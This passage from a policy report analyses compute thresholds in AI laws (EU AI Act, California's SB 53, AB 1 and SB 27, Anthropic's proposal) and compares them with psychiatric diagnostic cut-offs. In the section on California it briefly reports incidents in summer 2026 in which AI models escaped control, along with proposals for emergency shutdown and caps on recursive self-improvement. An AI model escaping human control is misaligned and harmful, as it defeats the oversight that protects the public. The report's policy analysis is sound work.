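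Sacks has a point if legislators want to cover only the few most capable models in the world, because a threshold of 10^25 FLOP will also cover many much less capable ones. His point is weaker for dangers that don't depend on how a model compares with others, such as help with a biological weapon.

### Would small firms have to comply?

The revenue and research conditions matter more for this question than the compute threshold. The table applies three sets of rules to four invented companies. "Covered" means the company would have the full duties for the model shown.

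| Company and model | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Anthropic's June proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $20 million in revenue; 2 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory with no revenue that spends $2 billion a year on AI research; 3 × 10^26 | Covered | Basic duties only | Covered |
| Retailer with $5 billion in revenue, $10 million of it from AI, and a small research budget; 2 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
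| Leading laboratory with $20 billion in AI revenue; 8 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered for this model | Covered |

Anthropic's proposal would place no duties on the start-up, so Sacks's worry about small firms doesn't directly apply to it. His argument would be a better criticism of the EU's law, which uses the same 10^25 threshold but has no exemption for companies with little revenue.

The proposal also handles the laboratory with no revenue better than SB 53 does, because its alternative condition of $1 billion in research spending would cover it.

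Whether Sacks's prediction about "most of Silicon Valley" comes true depends on how a law counts revenue. The June proposal counts only revenue from AI. If Congress counted total revenue instead, as California does, the retailer would have the same duties as a leading laboratory because of one model that cost about $7 million to train. Many established technology companies earn more than $500 million, and the falling price of computation will let more of them train such models. Even a test based on AI revenue would cover more companies over time as ordinary software firms began to sell AI products. Congress could limit both effects by counting only AI revenue and raising the threshold periodically. But a company with $500 million in revenue is not small, and spending $2 million on compliance would take 0.4% of that revenue.

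A "large developer" condition answers the objection about cost. But it worsens the problem the California Chamber of Commerce raised, that a small company can build a dangerous model, because it exempts small companies whatever their models can do. A legislature could give small developers a few inexpensive duties, such as reporting incidents, as California did.

### Would the threshold burden Anthropic most?

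Four days after Sacks's remarks, McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^25 might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. This is plausible if the effect is measured by the number of newly covered models. For example, if Anthropic and a rival each released eight models a year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 might newly cover five of Anthropic's models and only one of the rival's. These numbers are hypothetical because the real ones are secret.

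McCandlish could be right about the number of extra models but wrong about the expense, because extra models don't necessarily add much cost. Anthropic already tests its main models and publishes long reports about them. A large competitor with no safety framework might spend more on its one additional model than Anthropic spent on five.

McCandlish's claim still counts against the simplest version of the capture argument. A company that wanted to use a threshold against smaller rivals would choose one that covered them, but Anthropic's proposal exempts them. He also acknowledged that publishing information about Anthropic's training compute put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

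### Capture in the other direction

Companies can also use their influence to make a law too weak. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the leaked draft of Anthropic's bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, and arguably made it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim also argued that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety, and that a weak law could prevent a stronger one later.

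Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft put the company's June proposals into legislative language and left out some newer ideas it was still working on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that Cimino was willing to fix details but had missed the bill's central problem. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

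Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules that hurt its competitors, while Hashim thinks it wants rules that are easy on itself. The evidence fits Hashim's view better, because the exemptions spare small rivals most of the harm and his criticism doesn't depend on the threshold. Neither can prove what Anthropic intended. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) suggests the safer response, which is to regulate AI but not leave the regulation to Anthropic and OpenAI.

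*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. Liability needs no compute threshold, since anyone whose product causes harm can be sued, but it works less well for rare and very large harms. A company worth $20 million that causes $1 billion in damage can pay at most 2% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the small developers that Sacks wants to protect from regulation. Mandatory insurance could narrow the gap, but it would be another fixed cost.

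### Compute thresholds as protection for small and open developers

Supporters of compute thresholds think the effect on small firms is the opposite of what Sacks claims. LawAI, a legal research group, calls compute thresholds "an effective tool to right-size AI policy", especially when legislators combine them with exemptions and tiers of duties. With a compute threshold, a university group that trains a model with 10^22 operations can tell from a short calculation, without testing the model, that it has no duties.

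The trade groups' alternative for California could have been harder on small firms than the law they opposed. They wanted risk-based rules for all frontier models, regardless of the developer's size, so a start-up with a capable model would have had the same duties as Google.

Thresholds can also benefit developers who build on open models. SB 1047 set its fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million, and a volunteer adapting a large open model at home would have been far below both figures. But the company that published the original model would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose an unreasonable risk, even though it could not control what other people did with them. A compute threshold therefore protects small open-source developers better than it protects a large company that releases its weights. The exemption for open-weight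 models reported in Washington would protect both.

The protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. If the trend in the first table continues, a run of 10^25 operations will cost less than $2 million by 2028, which many start-ups and some university laboratories could afford. The EU has no revenue test, so it would then have to raise its threshold or exempt small developers to keep sparing them. Raising the threshold would also free large laboratories' more efficient models from the obligations, so an exemption based on revenue or research spending would reduce safety less.

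## How are thresholds revised once they are law?

There are four ways to change a threshold after it becomes law. The legislature can pass a new statute, let a regulator change the number by rule, order regular reviews that only recommend changes, or write a formula that moves the number automatically.

| Method | Who decides | How fast | What stops a bad change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute, such as California's AB 1 | The legislature and the governor | Normally the January after the bill passes | Hearings, votes in both houses, the governor's veto |
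| Regulator's rule, such as an EU delegated act | The European Commission | Usually three to six months after the Commission adopts it | Parliament or the Council can block it |
| Review that recommends, as in SB 53 | An agency advises and the legislature decides | Up to a year for the review, then the time a statute takes | Nothing changes unless the legislature acts |
| Automatic formula | Nobody, once the legislature has chosen the formula | As often as the formula provides | Only the limits in the formula itself |

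Ziosi and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting lets serious risks continue. Being able to revise a threshold quickly makes it safer to act early, because mistakes can soon be corrected, but it also makes it easier to replace a good threshold with a bad one.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025) call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. They expect any fixed number to become obsolete by default. They see three obstacles to changing it. Companies can't plan for sudden changes, legislators worry that an agency will stretch the law to cover things like ordinary chatbots, and state agencies may lack the expertise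 to choose a good number.

The proposed remedies include a fixed timetable, public comment, enough money and expert advice for the agency, and a clause that limits what it may do. In one example, the clause would let the agency extend the law only to models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk. An agency bound by that clause could have lowered California's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 after Anthropic disclosed that some of its smaller models had advanced the frontier, but not to 10^22, which would have covered university projects.

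Arnold and Bernardo say SB 1047 had no updating mechanism apart from an adjustment for inflation. This appears to be a mistake, because the bill would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year, with a board approving each change. SB 53 gives no agency this power.

### The Commission's power to move the EU threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which changes limited parts of an EU law without repeating the full legislative process.

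Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can block the act, but neither can amend it. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time.

The Act gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to change the threshold, and Kumar and Manning note that it can go up or down. Better algorithms let developers build a capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Better hardware lets more developers afford 10^25 operations, which is a reason to raise it if the category is meant only for the most advanced models.

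Raising the threshold would be the riskier change. Providers can contest a threshold that is too low, but if the Commission raised it to 10^26, providers of models between the old and new thresholds would no longer have to notify the Commission.

The Commission had not changed the 10^25 threshold in the official text as of 27 July 2026, nearly two years after the Act entered into force. The EU's lower threshold, 10^23, is easier to change because it appears only in guidelines that the Commission wrote and can revise without giving Parliament or the Council a veto.

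### What California's review has to consider

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update the law's three main definitions. Under the law, the aim is for "frontier model" to cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to cover developers who are at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to cover those with ample resources. The department reports to the legislature, which doesn't have to adopt the recommendations. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the State of California's official schedule, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives no end date for the annual reports.

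The department must take five matters into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether people can tell, before they begin training or deploying a model, that the law will cover them as developers
- how complex it is to work out whether the law covers a person or model
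- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

Training compute does well on advance notice and simplicity but less well on outside verification. Capability tests do worse on all three. The department could improve outside verification of training compute without changing the threshold by recommending that developers disclose their compute totals to the state.

The five matters do not include how well a definition tracks risk or how easily a developer can evade it. Arnold and Bernardo had recommended adding both to the draft report's criteria. The department can still consider them, because the law also requires it to assess evidence relevant to the law's purposes. But the list favours measures that are easy to apply, so the department is more likely to recommend a lower compute threshold than a different kind of test.

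Federal law could also limit California's choice. The department must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations as SB 53. If Congress enacted that number, the department could recommend 10^25 only if it concluded that 10^26 no longer served SB 53's purposes. Anthropic's disclosure would be good evidence for that conclusion, since SB 53 is supposed to cover models at the frontier.

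### California's first revision

The department collected comments through an online form and agreed to review only those received before 1 June 2026. Those comments predate the two events most relevant to revising the law, the Hugging Face break-in in July and Anthropic's disclosure in December. The department may still use later evidence from other sources.

Governor Newsom began a separate process on 18 September by ordering state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the order came amid alarm over incidents in which AI models had escaped control, and that it revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), agencies had until 16 November to make recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors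 inside AI companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. Newsom also told them to speed up implementation of two recent laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to have an audit.

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The agency had consulted the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. According to the Governor of California, the report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies. Its proposals would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

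These recommendations mainly concern what developers must do. On 7 December, legislators proposed changing the threshold by introducing AB 1 (the ASSURE Act) and SB 27 (the Keeping Human Control of AI Act). Both use a threshold of 10^25 operations. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bills carry out the report's recommendations and in some places go further.

The legislature therefore had a proposal for a lower threshold 25 days before the department's advice was due. Incidents and the governor's order started the revision. The annual review doesn't seem to have prompted it, but may still influence the final number.

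Neither bill is law yet. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Newsom will have left office before either bill could reach the governor, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign them.

### What AB 1 and SB 27 would change

AB 1 would amend SB 53, while SB 27 would add limits on how the biggest developers use AI to build better AI.

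| | SB 53 now | AB 1 | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 | More than 10^25 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development | Developers with a model above 10^25 that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months |
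| Main duties for that group | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | Evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside the company | Limits on computation for AI research, and a delay before using new models for it |

AB 1 would also require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. According to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a page by the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, developers would have to report loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

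Measuring spending instead of revenue would close a gap in SB 53, because a laboratory that spends heavily on frontier research but has no revenue would then count as a large frontier developer.

AB 1 would also cover some small companies. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations would become a frontier developer and have to meet the basic requirements that apply to all such developers. David Sacks's objection about start-ups therefore applies more directly to AB 1 than to Anthropic's June proposal. The burden on the start-up would depend on how light the basic requirements are, and it would face embedded evaluators only if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research.

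If AB 1 passed, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would count as a frontier model in California, but not in New York or Illinois until their legislatures changed their statutes.

Timing is a particular problem for SB 27 because its main limits would begin on 1 April 2027, less than four months after its introduction, while California bills usually take effect the following January. According to Moses, a bill that has to take effect sooner needs an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote, unless the state acts through the budget, an executive order or emergency powers. If AB 1 passed in 2027 without an urgency clause, it would probably take effect in January 2028. If better methods cut compute requirements by a factor of three a year, a capability that took 10^25 operations in December 2026 would take about 3 × 10^24 by then.

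SB 27 would also let the Office of Emergency Services impose other limits on the pace of AI development from July 2027, without a new statute each time. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps on research computation quarterly. New limits would need formal findings and a review of less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. These requirements closely resemble the safeguards that Arnold and Bernardo recommend. But reviewing the caps every quarter would require a lot of expertise, and a state emergency office would have to hire much of it.

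### Research could move below 10^25

The most detailed criticism of SB 27 comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*, an article from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. They nonetheless endorse the bill because they want AI development to slow down, and they advised one of its sponsors.

The bill has two main limits. A company that meets the $1 billion spending condition could use only a set percentage of its computation for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would also have to wait a set period after finishing a frontier model before using the model to automate that research. The bill leaves both the percentage and the waiting period blank for now.

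Lifland and colleagues object that both limits cover only models above 10^25 operations. A company could train a new model with 9 × 10^24 operations and use it for research immediately, while its larger models had to wait. They think methods are probably improving fast enough for the new model to outperform larger, older models that had already waited out a delay of several months.

That depends on how large the older models are. Suppose the delay is six months and training methods become three times as efficient each year, or about 1.7 times in six months. A new model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations would then match an older one trained with about 1.6 × 10^25. To match an older model trained with 10^26, it would need methods to improve elevenfold in those six months. At a company with very large models, better pre-training alone would have to advance much faster than threefold a year for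 the exemption to defeat the delay. Reinforcement learning could narrow the gap, and so could distillation if the final wording allows a company to train a small model on a restricted model's outputs.

Even so, the exemption seems hard to justify. SB 27's limits already apply only to companies that spend more than $1 billion on frontier research, so start-ups don't need a separate exemption for small models. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Setting it at 10^23 would still exempt minor tools, but not a useful research model.

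The 10^25 threshold also affects which companies the limits cover. The $1 billion condition counts only research spending on models above 10^25, so a company that spent $5 billion on AI research would not be capped if only $900 million went to those models. A company could also leave the research to start-ups that use its models, because their work would not count towards its cap.

They also worry that SB 27 lets each developer choose how to measure its computation. Suppose a company uses half of its chips for research and the other half to serve customers. Research takes 50% of the total if computation is measured by the chips' peak capacity. But if the research chips run at 20% of their peak speed and the others at 40%, research takes only a third of the operations actually performed. A 40% cap would restrict the company under the first method but not the second. A company with several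 types of chip could reduce the reported share further by choosing which chips to use for research.

Requiring every developer to use the same method would remove much of this freedom. The bill also requires no independent verification until October 2028, and the regulator would have no power to audit companies before then. A company could therefore exploit its choice of method for the first 18 months of the cap before anyone outside had to check its figures.

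### Thresholds that follow the largest model

An automatic formula would avoid waiting for a legislature or regulator. Kumar and Manning describe "frontier-connected" thresholds, also called frontier-relative thresholds, which depend on the largest training run to date:

threshold = compute of the largest training run so far ÷ 10^*k*

With *k* = 1, the threshold is a tenth of the largest run. In their illustration, a regulator fixes the threshold at the start of a three-month period and applies extra reporting duties to any model above it trained in that period. If the largest run so far took 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold for the next three months would be 3 × 10^25.

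The table gives their median forecasts for the number of new models above such thresholds each year, with 90% intervals in brackets. For comparison, the last row shows the yearly increases in their median forecast for a fixed threshold of 10^25.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a third of the largest run (*k* = 0.5) | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
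| A tenth of the largest run (*k* = 1) | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
| About a thirtieth of the largest run (*k* = 1.5) | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |
| Fixed at 10^25 | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |

The medians for frontier-relative thresholds stay level because the forecast assumes that the largest run grows in step with total training compute. Models within a factor of ten of the largest take about 90% of that total. Their number is therefore roughly

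0.9 ÷ (*s* × *a*)

where *s* is the largest run's share of the year's training compute and *a* is the average size of the covered models as a fraction of the largest. Total compute doesn't appear in the formula, so its growth has no effect on the count. In the forecast, a typical value of *s* is 0.16. If the sizes of the covered models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, *a* is about 0.39, and the formula gives 14 models, close to the forecast medians.

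The same formula shows why the intervals are so wide. The threshold would cover about five models if the largest run took half of all training compute, and about 46 if it took 5%. Actual counts have also varied. Kumar and Manning found 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. A regulator expecting an average of 15 new models a year would need enough staff to handle 30.

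### The same model over three years

The weakness of a frontier-relative threshold becomes clear over a few years. Suppose that the largest training run grows fourfold each year while better methods make each operation three times as effective. A developer trains a new model with 4 × 10^25 operations every year:

| Year | Largest run so far | Threshold (a tenth of it) | Compute the new model's capability would have taken in year 1 | Covered? |
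|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | No |
| 3 | 4.8 × 10^27 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 | No |

The year 3 model is more capable than the largest year 1 model, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, but the year 3 model's training compute is only a twelfth of the new threshold. If the largest year 1 model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the year 3 model probably can too, and its developer has no duty to test it. A fixed threshold of 10^25 operations would cover the developer's models in all three years.

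A law could continue to cover existing models after the threshold rises, including the developer's first model. That would solve only part of the problem, because the newer and more capable models would still be exempt. It would also make the regulator's workload grow again. At 15 new models a year, the regulator would have 60 to watch after four years unless it released some. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting models that have fallen out of use or have not contributed to a particular risk after months on the market. Either exemption would be harder to apply to an open-weight model, because nobody can track every copy.

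Kumar and Manning point out that the choice of threshold depends on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute amount of compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A frontier-relative threshold makes some sense for hacking, but for biological weapons the threshold should fall as methods improve. In the example, a threshold that started at 3 × 10^25 and tracked a constant level of capability would fall to 3.3 × 10^24 by year 3, while the frontier-relative threshold would be 144 times as high.

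A falling threshold can come to cover small developers. If year 1 were 2026 and computation kept getting cheaper at its recent rate, a training run of 3.3 × 10^24 operations would cost about $600,000 in 2028. Many small companies and university groups could afford that, so the duties would have to be light, perhaps a short set of biology tests. A legislature could use both kinds of threshold, with the falling one triggering those tests and the frontier-relative one triggering more expensive duties such as embedded evaluators.

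Frontier-relative thresholds also do poorly on most of the practical criteria in SB 53's review. A developer planning a six-month training run could not know what the threshold would be when the run ended, because a competitor might finish a larger one first. Outsiders could not check the threshold while the compute of the largest models remained secret. Companies could also affect the threshold by how they reported their runs. If the company with the largest run overstated its compute by a factor of three, the threshold would triple for everyone, and some of that company's smaller models might fall below it. A regulator would need to verify the compute of the largest run before using it in the formula, and tell developers the threshold well before they started training.

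## What does psychiatry show about cutting a continuum into categories?

Psychiatry shows that a category can be useful even if its boundary is arbitrary, and that a small change to the boundary can greatly change how many people fall inside it. American psychiatrists take most of their boundaries from the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM. The third edition, DSM-III, came out in 1980 and the fifth, DSM-5, in 2013.

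Clinicians give yes-or-no diagnoses for suffering that comes in degrees, and other institutions act on those diagnoses. Insurers generally pay for treatment only if the clinician puts a diagnosis on the claim. Schools use diagnoses as evidence when they decide which children get special education. American states may not execute a prisoner with an intellectual disability, so courts have to decide which prisoners have one.

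### Five symptoms in two weeks

To diagnose major depression, a clinician counts symptoms from a list of nine: depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, changes in appetite or weight, disturbed sleep, agitation or slowness, tiredness, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, and thoughts of death or suicide. The diagnosis requires at least five during the same two weeks, including one of the first two, and the symptoms must cause significant distress or impairment.

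227 combinations of symptoms satisfy this rule, and two patients with the same diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. *Problematic features of episode-based definitions of depression* points out that the minimum duration separates an episode of 13 days from one of 14, but puts the 14-day episode in the same category as one that lasts a year.

*The Development of the Feighner Criteria* (Kendler, Muñoz and Murphy, 2010) traces the symptom count for depression back to a 1957 study by Cassidy and colleagues, who required six symptoms out of ten. When a researcher later asked Cassidy why he had chosen six, he replied, "It sounded about right." A group at Washington University in St. Louis revised his list in the late 1960s. They dropped constipation, because most constipated people aren't depressed, and added guilt. Their criteria, published in 1972, required five symptoms out of eight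 for a "definite" case and four for a "probable" one.

Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, described a similar process to the psychiatrist Daniel Carlat in 2007. According to Carlat's *Dr. Robert Spitzer*, the committee asked clinicians and researchers how many symptoms they would want to see, and settled on five by consensus. Spitzer said four "just seemed like not enough" and six "seemed like too much". Psychiatrists had tried out the criteria on patients, but he said these trials didn't reveal a sharp dividing line either.

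The five-symptom threshold was arbitrary, but it was a large improvement on having no standard criteria. Studies from 1949 onwards had found that two psychiatrists diagnosing the same patient agreed hardly more often than they would have by chance. Participants at a 1953 conference on psychiatric treatment concluded that nobody could judge which therapies worked, partly because researchers had no standard criteria for diagnosis. A shared rule requiring five symptoms let researchers study similar patients, as would a shared rule requiring six.

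The St. Louis group also had to choose between measuring an input and measuring its effects. An earlier set of criteria for alcoholism had included drinking the equivalent of 54 ounces of whiskey a week, but researchers found it hard to establish how much people really drank. When they reviewed 96 people with the diagnosis, ignoring the quantity and frequency of drinking didn't change the result, so the group left both out. AI legislators have the opposite problem, because training compute is much easier to measure than its effects.

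### Is there a natural break at five?

If major depression were a distinct condition with its boundary at five symptoms, the risk of later illness should jump between four symptoms and five. In *Boundaries of Major Depression*, Kendler and Gardner (1998) looked for that jump in interviews with 2,163 female twins from a Virginia registry, most of whom were interviewed twice more over about five years. They checked whether a woman's symptoms in the first interview predicted major depression later, and whether symptoms in one twin predicted major depression in the other, which would suggest a shared family risk.

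The risk generally rose with the number of symptoms, with no jump at five. Women with three or four symptoms already had a significantly higher risk than women without a depressive syndrome. A straight line fitted the data well, and adding a break anywhere along it did not significantly improve the fit. The break that came closest to doing so was between six and seven symptoms, but it appeared in the women's own later episodes and not in their twins.

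The two-week rule did no better, since episodes of 5 to 13 days predicted later depression slightly more strongly than episodes of 14 to 29 days. Kendler and Gardner did find one significant jump in the risk of later episodes, among women with severe symptoms or impairment, but it was not at the DSM's threshold and did not appear in the women's twins.

The sample was entirely female, and memory errors could have hidden a real boundary. Kendler and Gardner also tested the criteria one at a time, so there might be a distinct depressive illness that these criteria fail to identify. But the result is good evidence that the five-symptom threshold is a convention. The right number depends on what follows from a diagnosis. A low cut-off makes sense for offering a few sessions of therapy, and a higher one for prescribing a drug with serious side effects.

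Nobody appears to have found a natural break in danger at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP either. Legislators therefore have to defend their thresholds in the same way, by comparing the harm of missing a model with the cost of the duties.

### People below the line disappear from the evidence

A cut-off also affects what researchers can learn later. People just below it go unrecognised in primary care and community surveys, according to *Definitions and factors associated with subthreshold depressive conditions*, and researchers often leave them out of brain-imaging and genetic studies. Kendler and Gardner could test the cut-off only because they had interviewed women on both sides of it.

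California's SB 53 has the same weakness, because the state would need to study models below 10^26 operations before lowering the threshold but will learn little about them. A legislature could require a sample of developers below the threshold to report a few basic facts, such as training compute and standard test results.

The International Classification of Diseases, which many other countries use, has a partial remedy. Its tenth edition grades depressive episodes as mild, moderate or severe according to the number of symptoms. Grading reduces the difference between neighbouring cases, much as the EU's two tiers of general-purpose models do, but it still leaves a cut-off at the bottom.

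Kendler's *The Phenomenology of Major Depression* compares the DSM criteria with descriptions in psychiatric textbooks. The textbooks described 18 symptoms and signs, of which the DSM criteria cover ten. He considers the omissions harmless as long as psychiatrists treat the criteria as signs of a disorder, but thinks the field has come to treat them as the disorder itself. Someone who assumes that a model is safe because its developer used fewer than 10^26 operations to train it makes the same mistake, by treating a proxy for risk as the risk itself.

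### Two clinicians and one patient

A written definition doesn't guarantee that people will apply it alike. In the DSM-5 field trials, pairs of clinicians separately interviewed the same patients, and Regier and colleagues (2013) measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the clinicians always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. It was 0.28 for major depression and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder.

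Suppose two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30 of the same 100 patients. By chance they would agree on 58. A kappa of 0.28 means they agree on about 70, but most of those are patients neither considers depressed. When one clinician diagnoses depression, the other agrees only about half the time.

The trials were a harder test than much earlier research because the clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way instead of reading out a fixed list of questions. Most people are also diagnosed through ordinary interviews like these. Some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in patients' moods between the two interviews.

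Compute thresholds largely avoid this problem, since two engineers with the same records and counting rules should reach nearly the same total. Capability thresholds do face it, and Anthropic's chemistry experts disagreed about Claude Mythos 5.1 at least as much as these clinicians did about their patients.

### Changing the definition changes who counts

DSM-5 kept the rule of five symptoms in two weeks but removed an exception for grief. Under DSM-IV, a clinician would normally not diagnose major depression within two months of a loved one's death unless the person had particularly serious symptoms, such as suicidal thoughts. Since 2013, a grieving person with five symptoms can qualify for the diagnosis after two weeks.

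Critics objected that dropping the exception for grief turned ordinary grief into an illness. Kendler, who worked on the new edition, answered that the old manual had made no such exception for people who became depressed after a divorce or the loss of a job. Critics could accept his argument for consistency and extend the exception to those losses instead. In 2022 the association added a separate diagnosis of prolonged grief, with its own cut-off of 12 months for adults.

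For attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), DSM-5 raised the age by which symptoms must have appeared from 7 to 12. It also lowered the number of symptoms that adults need from six to five. *Performance of the Adult ADHD Self-Report Scale-v1.1* shows how much such rules can matter in one small group, 40 adults with major depression:

| Rule | Adults who met it |
|---|---|
| At least six current symptoms of one type | 20 |
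| The same, with symptoms before age 7 | 7 |
| The same, with impairment (the full DSM-IV definition) | 5 |
| At least five current symptoms, as in DSM-5, before any age rule | 26 |

The old age limit excluded 13 of the 20 depressed adults with enough ADHD symptoms. In children, the limit mattered much less. Polanczyk and colleagues (2010) followed more than 2,000 British children and calculated that raising the limit to 12 would increase the share with ADHD by age 12 by only 0.1 percentage points. The results probably differ because depressed adults often have trouble concentrating for other reasons and have to remember when it began. A forecast of how many cases a new threshold will add therefore depends on which people the researchers study.

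The largest predicted change concerned autism. McPartland, Reichow and Volkmar (2012) applied a draft of the DSM-5 criteria to the records of 933 people from an earlier field trial, 657 of whom had a clinical diagnosis on the autism spectrum. Only 61% of the 657 met the draft criteria. Among those with Asperger's disorder, a diagnosis for people without delayed language, only 25% did. The draft criteria correctly excluded about 95% of the people without autism.

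These records were nearly 20 years old, and the clinicians who made them had not asked about everything in the new criteria. Huerta and colleagues (2012) used more detailed data on more than 4,000 children with a diagnosis and found that 91% would keep it under the new criteria. McPartland and colleagues' figure is therefore probably too pessimistic. DSM-5 also includes a note that people with a well-established diagnosis under the old manual should receive the new one. This protected existing patients but not people with the same symptoms who were assessed later.

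Under the previous manual, an elated or irritable mood alone could satisfy the first condition for mania, but DSM-5 also requires increased activity or energy. *Bipolar disorders in DSM-5* objects that this change moves some patients below the threshold "for no apparent reason".

### Moving the IQ line

Intellectual disability is the closest parallel to a compute threshold because clinicians have long used a number to help define it. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the bell curve gives the share of people below any score. In 1973 the main American professional association in the field lowered its cut-off from about 85 to about 70.

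In 1992 the association raised the line to "approximately 70 to 75", which caused much controversy, and by 2002 the line had returned to about 70. Justice Samuel Alito recounts this history in his dissent in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), a U.S. Supreme Court death-penalty case.

| Period | IQ cut-off | Share of people at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1973 | About 85 | 16% |
| 1973 to 1992 | About 70 | 2.3% |
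| 1992 to 2002 | About 70 to 75 | 2.3% to 4.8% |
| Since 2002 | About 70 | 2.3% |

The 1973 change removed more than 28 million Americans from the range in which a clinician could diagnose a disability, without any change in their abilities. Most of them had never had a diagnosis, which also requires difficulty with everyday skills.

Raising the line by five points in 1992 could have doubled the number of people in the range, but most states ignored the change. In 2000, only four states used the new definition, and 44 still used the association's 1983 version. A professional body can revise its threshold without changing laws that rely on the old one. Alito also argued that courts shouldn't tie constitutional rights to definitions that private associations keep changing. SB 53 has a similar difficulty because it makes large developers follow capability thresholds that they write and revise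 themselves.

### Old tests and new norms

The IQ cutoff also shifts without anyone deciding to change it. During the twentieth century, Americans' average scores rose by about 0.3 points a year, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Publishers replace their tests with harder ones every 15 to 20 years to bring the average back to 100. Until they do, a score of 70 falls at a lower and lower percentile of the population.

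A widely used children's IQ test from 1974 was not replaced until 1991. At 0.31 points a year, average scores would have risen about 5.3 points over those 17 years, so by the end a child who scored 70 on the old test would have scored about 65 on a new one. If scores follow a bell curve, about 230 in every 10,000 children scored 70 or less when the test was new, but only about 90 did just before it was replaced. The new test brought the number back to about 230.

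Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci (2003) found this effect in school records from nine sites. Children near or just below the cut-off lost an average of 5.6 points when they moved to the new test, very close to the calculated loss. They were also more likely to be diagnosed with intellectual disability than similar children who took the old test twice. Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo* reports that, as a result, diagnoses are lowest near the end of a test's period of use and rise sharply when a harder test comes out. Nationally, the number of pupils receiving services for intellectual disability fell for 12 years, then began to rise soon after the 1991 test came out.

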